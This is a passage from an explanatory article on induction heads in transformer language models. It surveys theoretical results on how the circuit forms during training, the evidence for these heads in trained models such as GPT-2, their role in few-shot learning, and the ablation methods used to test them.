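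For two layers with one head each, 28 numbers describe all such combinations, and training mostly uses four. Three of them correspond to $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, and the fourth stores the memorized partners. When Musat and colleagues trained only these four numbers, training followed nearly the same course as without the restriction. They prove that training preserves weights of this form, but they show only experimentally that a randomly initialized network moves towards it.

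The memorized partners came first because a single matrix in the output layer can store them. Once it has, the induction head gets almost no gradient from texts where the partner is the right answer. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which have no memorized partner, and let $f_v$ be the chance that a common token has an unusual successor in a given text, such as "Baker" after "Alan". The gradient for the induction head then shrinks to a fraction

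$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its normal size. If both shares are 10 percent, the fraction is 0.19. If it stayed constant throughout, the induction head would take about five times as long to form. With no rare tokens and no unusual successors, the gradient would almost disappear.

By contrast, if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a text, the gradient is about $b$ times as large, as long as the text also contains many more unrelated pairs.

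These results assume perpendicular embeddings and fixed value matrices. They also combine the query and key matrices into one, which removes the product that causes exponential growth in Wang and colleagues' model. The predicted delay is therefore most reliable for comparing datasets.

### Which layers form the circuit

In a model with three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting weights and recorded which circuit training produced. One weight helps layer 2 match tokens that layer 1 has copied, and the other helps layer 3 match tokens that layer 2 has copied.

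Which circuit emerged from training sometimes depended on starting weights that the circuit doesn't use. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 emerged when its own weights started out large, but the circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a larger starting weight that isn't part of it. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need two weights to start out large, although it uses only one of them.

Musat and colleagues suggest an explanation. The circuits in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 both use layer 1 to copy the previous token, so they can develop together. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both because it uses layer 2 for copying. A large weight between layers 2 and 3 may therefore delay the circuit in layers 1 and 3 long enough for the circuit in layers 1 and 2 to dominate. The boundaries between dominant circuits were sharp except between the two that share layer 1, which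 fits this account.

So even in this small network, the same data and architecture don't determine where the induction head forms. Trained weights can also include components that a minimal construction doesn't need. In deeper networks trained on 2-hop induction, Musat and colleagues found extra components that slightly raised accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens.

### A shortcut through position

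A network may also learn to find the answer by its position instead of by matching tokens. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study texts with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, a trigger and its successor, another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, and the trigger again, so the answer is always the middle token. For $\ell = 2$, the text could be C D A B E F A, with the answer B at position 4 of 7.

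An induction head solves this task, but so does a head that attends from position 7 to position 4. The two differ on C A B D E F A, where the answer is B, at position 3, but the positional head would return D.

Whether training finds induction depends on how much $\ell$ varies. If $q_\ell$ is the probability of each value, Kawata and colleagues define the max-sum ratio as

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

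With $N_{\text{trg}}$ possible triggers, the trained network provably handles all positions if $R$ is below a threshold of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. If $R$ is above another threshold of the same order, the network fails on some texts with unequal gaps.

The rule follows from what one gradient step stores. Only texts with a given $\ell$ strengthen the pair of positions for that $\ell$. The pair that matches a trigger with itself is strengthened by the fraction $1/N_{\text{trg}}$ of texts that contain that trigger, whatever their length. Longer texts contribute less to both pairs because attention starts out uniform, which is why the ratio divides by $\ell$.

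For equally likely values of $\ell$, the ratio comes out as follows:

| Values of $\ell$ | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 only | 1 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 |
| 100 to 109 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 109 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 100 | 0.19 |

A wider range is not always better. Values from 1 to 100 give a higher ratio than values from 10 to 19 because the shortest texts provide a strong positional signal. Using only long texts lowers the ratio, but each training example then takes more compute.

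The theorem covers a single attention layer whose embeddings already contain the previous token and whose two matrices are each trained with one large gradient step. It therefore applies only to matching and does not show whether varied data also helps a first layer learn to copy the previous token. Kawata and colleagues report a similar transition under standard gradient-based training on synthetic data.

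Bietti and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied how the triggers' successors were chosen in training. Networks trained on successors drawn from the usual bigram statistics became less accurate when tested on unusual successors, while networks trained on uniformly random successors did well on both kinds.

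## What the proofs say about circuits in language models

In the synthetic experiments, models have little to learn besides induction. Models trained on ordinary text can reduce their errors in many other ways, but researchers still found induction heads in them more than two years before the one-layer lower bound appeared.

### Copying in one-layer models

Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the matrices of each head in a one-layer model to get two large tables. One gives the attention score for every pair of a current and an earlier token. The other gives each attended token's effect on the score of every possible next token. A skip-trigram combines one entry from each table.

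With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the second table alone has 2.5 billion entries, so they also summarized it using eigenvectors, which are vectors that a matrix only rescales. If the scaling factor (the eigenvalue) is positive, attending to a certain mix of tokens makes those same tokens more probable, which is a sign of copying. By this measure, 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying. The measure is imperfect because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

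These heads copy an earlier token if it often follows the current token in general, regardless of what followed the current token earlier in the text. Tokenizers often store " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph", which is closer to induction. A first-layer head can do this because " Ralph" itself indicates that "alph" should follow "R", so the key for that token doesn't need to include information about a neighbouring token.

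These models mostly learned skip-trigrams, but a single layer can do more because giving one token more attention leaves less for the others. The construction with one head per pair is an example of this.

### The abrupt gain with more layers

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, once each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In-context learning improved abruptly only in models with at least two layers. In the large models, this happened between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1 to 2 percent of the way through training, as induction heads formed. More than three quarters of the final improvement came in that window.

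The changes in individual predictions also fit induction. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times "Mrs" had appeared before.

Removing heads from small attention-only models showed that almost all of their in-context learning came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their full-scale models, where the evidence is largely that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves. This evidence is also weaker for the large models than for the small ones, because the team saved only about 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one.

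Equal scores on this measure also don't imply that two models use the same mechanism. Loss fell by about 0.4 nats between the 50th and the 500th token in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model predicted tokens better throughout the text, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins.

### Copying and few-shot learning

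"In-context learning" also refers to few-shot learning, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on both kinds of in-context learning.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples, then replaced one head's output with its average over correctly labelled prompts. If this made the right answer more probable, the head carried information about the task.

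In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score had no heads in common. But function-vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads, so removing induction heads may also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy no more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

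On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, by contrast, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms the split between the two measures. It also finds that, after the first few tokens, the damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levels off, while the damage from removing induction heads keeps growing through the text. A lookup should behave this way, because later tokens have more earlier text to match.

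The earlier claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning is therefore too broad. They matter for using a long context, but few-shot learning in larger models depends mainly on function-vector heads. Induction may still help function-vector heads form. Yin and Steinhardt found that many of them started as induction heads during training, and that none became induction heads later.

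The causal evidence is stronger for copying itself. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

### The construction beside the trained circuit

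The two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed matches the hand-built network closely:

| Part of the construction | Counterpart in the trained model |
|---|---|
| The first-layer head attends to the previous token | One head mostly does so, with some weight on the current token and the token two back |
| The second layer matches the current token with the copied one | The matrix that compares them has overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues |
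| The second layer outputs the token it attends to | The matrix from attended tokens to predictions also has positive eigenvalues |
| A start token takes the attention when nothing matches | The heads attend to the start token and add almost nothing |

Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads drew on a single first-layer head, but a software bug had distorted the measurement. In the corrected version, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads may therefore match more than one token of context, as the in-context n-gram constructions do.

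Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, looked for the same connections without running any text through the model. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, each head writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and a later head computes its keys from another 64-dimensional subspace. The overlap between the two ranges from 0 to 64 and averages $64^2/768$, or about 5.3, for random subspaces.

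In a two-layer attention-only model, the overlap was large only between the top induction head and each of the two strongest previous-token heads. GPT-2 small had many more heads of both kinds. Its previous-token heads, including head 11 in layer 4 and head 6 in layer 5, had some of the highest overlaps with the keys of induction heads.

The first-layer head in the one-hot construction ignores what the tokens are. But *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examined a previous-token head numbered 4.11, apparently the same one, and found that its attention partly depends on what the tokens are. Removing components that respond to names suppressed its attention from "went" back to "John". A learned head can therefore work better on some tokens than on others.

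Matches need not be exact either. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that copied repeated random tokens but also followed a sentence across English, French and German, attending to the word that should come next in meaning. Another head handled lines such as "June grape: 1", where the number labels a category, in this case a month followed by a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines from the right category. The construction allows inexact matches if similar tokens have similar embeddings, but a first layer that only copies tokens doesn't produce categories like these, so earlier layers would have to compute them.

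Feed-forward layers, which most of the constructions omit, can matter as much as the heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how removing parts of small open models affects copying. In a model with 70 million parameters, removing the strongest induction head changed the copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward layer next to that head changed it by 2.16.

Perhaps the largest difference is in accuracy. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested language models on 256-token texts in which a random pair A B occurs once and A appears again at the end. The top prediction was B in 4.05 percent of cases for Pythia 1B, 4.80 percent for OLMoE and 1.00 percent for OLMo 1B. Guessing among the roughly 9,900 possible tokens would succeed 0.01 percent of the time, so the models use the earlier pair, but they are far from solving the induction task as the theorems define it.

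This may be sensible behaviour for a language model. A single earlier pair is weak evidence about the next token, and the model's general statistics can outweigh it, as in Wang and Sato's formula. A long repeated passage is much stronger evidence. On repeated random sequences, the best heads in *Reading Without a Reader* had induction scores between 0.87 and 0.98 out of 1.

### Does the theorem explain why one layer fails?

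The one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues formed no induction heads and gained little from a longer context. The lower bound of Sanford and colleagues is too weak at these context lengths to explain this.

The small models had 12 heads, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The 499 tokens before the 500th can contain 249 of Alice's tokens, at 16 bits each, or about 4,000 bits in total. By the earlier estimate, a layer of this size with 16-bit numbers can carry about 51,000 bits, so the theorem rules out induction in one layer only towards the end of the models' 8,192-token context. The separate bound for linear read-outs is stricter, but at 499 tokens it requires 12 heads, the number these models have. Both bounds concern the worst case, whereas Olsson and colleagues averaged over ordinary texts.

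The argument about first-layer keys better explains the missing heads, because it applies to texts of any length and heads of any dimension. It rules out the induction head but not every other way of finding the answer. A model could still gather the whole text and search it with a large read-out, for example, but training may be unlikely to produce such solutions.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) similarly attributes the failure of its single-layer models on a synthetic copying task to the lack of a second layer that could build on the first. In its two-layer models, the error dropped just as previous-token heads appeared in the first layer and induction heads in the second.

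### Existence and use

Even a language model with dozens of layers doesn't necessarily use a two-layer construction just because one exists. The constant-width construction, for example, stores tokens and positions as points on a circle, but that is no reason to expect a language model to do the same.

The evidence for the previous-token circuit comes from trained models instead, and it covers specific heads and behaviours. Xu identified three to six induction heads in each model he tested and removed them together. This had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. However, when the undamaged model is right only 1 to 5 percent of the time, even a complete loss of accuracy is a drop of at most 5 percentage points.

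A construction doesn't tell us where a circuit will be in a trained model either. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times, each from different random starting weights, to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. The model learned the task in all six runs but used different heads in each.

### Other wirings

In one of those six runs, the four heads that mattered were all in the first layer. They attended directly to the codeword, and removing them reduced accuracy from about 96 to 20 percent. The codewords came from a fixed list of 512, so the heads could probably recognize one without knowing what preceded it. Recalling something from earlier in a text therefore doesn't always require induction.

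True induction can also work without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 does this through a mechanism they call pointer arithmetic. In the text A B C A, an early head attends from the last A to the first one and copies its position, 1. A later head uses that position to compute a query for position 2 and retrieves B. The lookup depends on a changed query rather than changed keys. The shortcut for odd numbers of hops in the $k$-hop construction uses the same idea.

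Pointer arithmetic requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained lack. The weights of GPT-2 small also contain strong connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, so a model may use both these connections and pointer arithmetic. Removing one mechanism might then have little effect because the other still works.

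Masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, need a different arrangement. At a blank, the current token is always the same mask symbol, so it can't serve as a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) found that first-layer heads give the blank and the possible answer each a copy of a neighbouring token, and the induction head then compares the two copies. Some heads use the token before the blank, and others use the token after it.

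That circuit also copied imperfectly. When one of its induction heads attended to a token, the head's output favored that token over all others for only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary.

### What the theory predicts

The theory supports the prediction that, in a standard transformer, a head that truly matches tokens should not appear in the first layer but can appear in any later one. The models of Olsson and colleagues fit this prediction, as does their finding that one-layer models also improve when given smeared keys.

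The constructions also show what to look for in the weights. If a previous-token head supplies an induction head, the first should write to a part of the residual stream that overlaps with the part the second uses to compute its keys. If the heads use pointer arithmetic instead, the overlap should be with the part used to compute the queries. Yamagiwa and colleagues' method can measure both. A large overlap shows that information could pass between two heads, but not that it does so on a given text.

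If no previous-token head feeds an induction head, the lower-bound proof suggests looking for another mechanism that acts before the final lookup. A short convolution or an earlier head could combine neighbouring tokens, or an earlier head could bring the match's position to the query.

### What causal evidence has to add

A head can show a perfect induction attention pattern without comparing any tokens. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction on 50 random tokens followed by the same 50. The right position is always 49 tokens back, so a head that simply attends 49 tokens back would get a full score. Varying the length of the repeated sequence would expose such a head.

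Removing a head shows that something depends on it, but not which connection matters. To test the circuit, one would remove the previous-token head's output only from the induction head's keys. If the circuit works as in the construction, the induction head should lose the match. Restoring that input should bring the match back, as it did when Arora and colleagues restored a single internal vector in their small models.

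A null result can also be misleading. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing one of several heads that do similar work can understate its importance, partly because the model's final layer normalization rescales what remains. Researchers therefore have to remove such heads both separately and together, and compare the results with those of removing random heads from the same layers.

The effect of removing heads depends as much on the behaviour being measured as on which heads are removed. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one induction head clearly affected copying. But Yin and Steinhardt found that in their smallest models, removing induction heads affected the gain from a longer context no more than removing random heads did. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments removed different sets of heads by different methods. A head can also be essential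 for repeating a random sequence but contribute little to predicting ordinary text.
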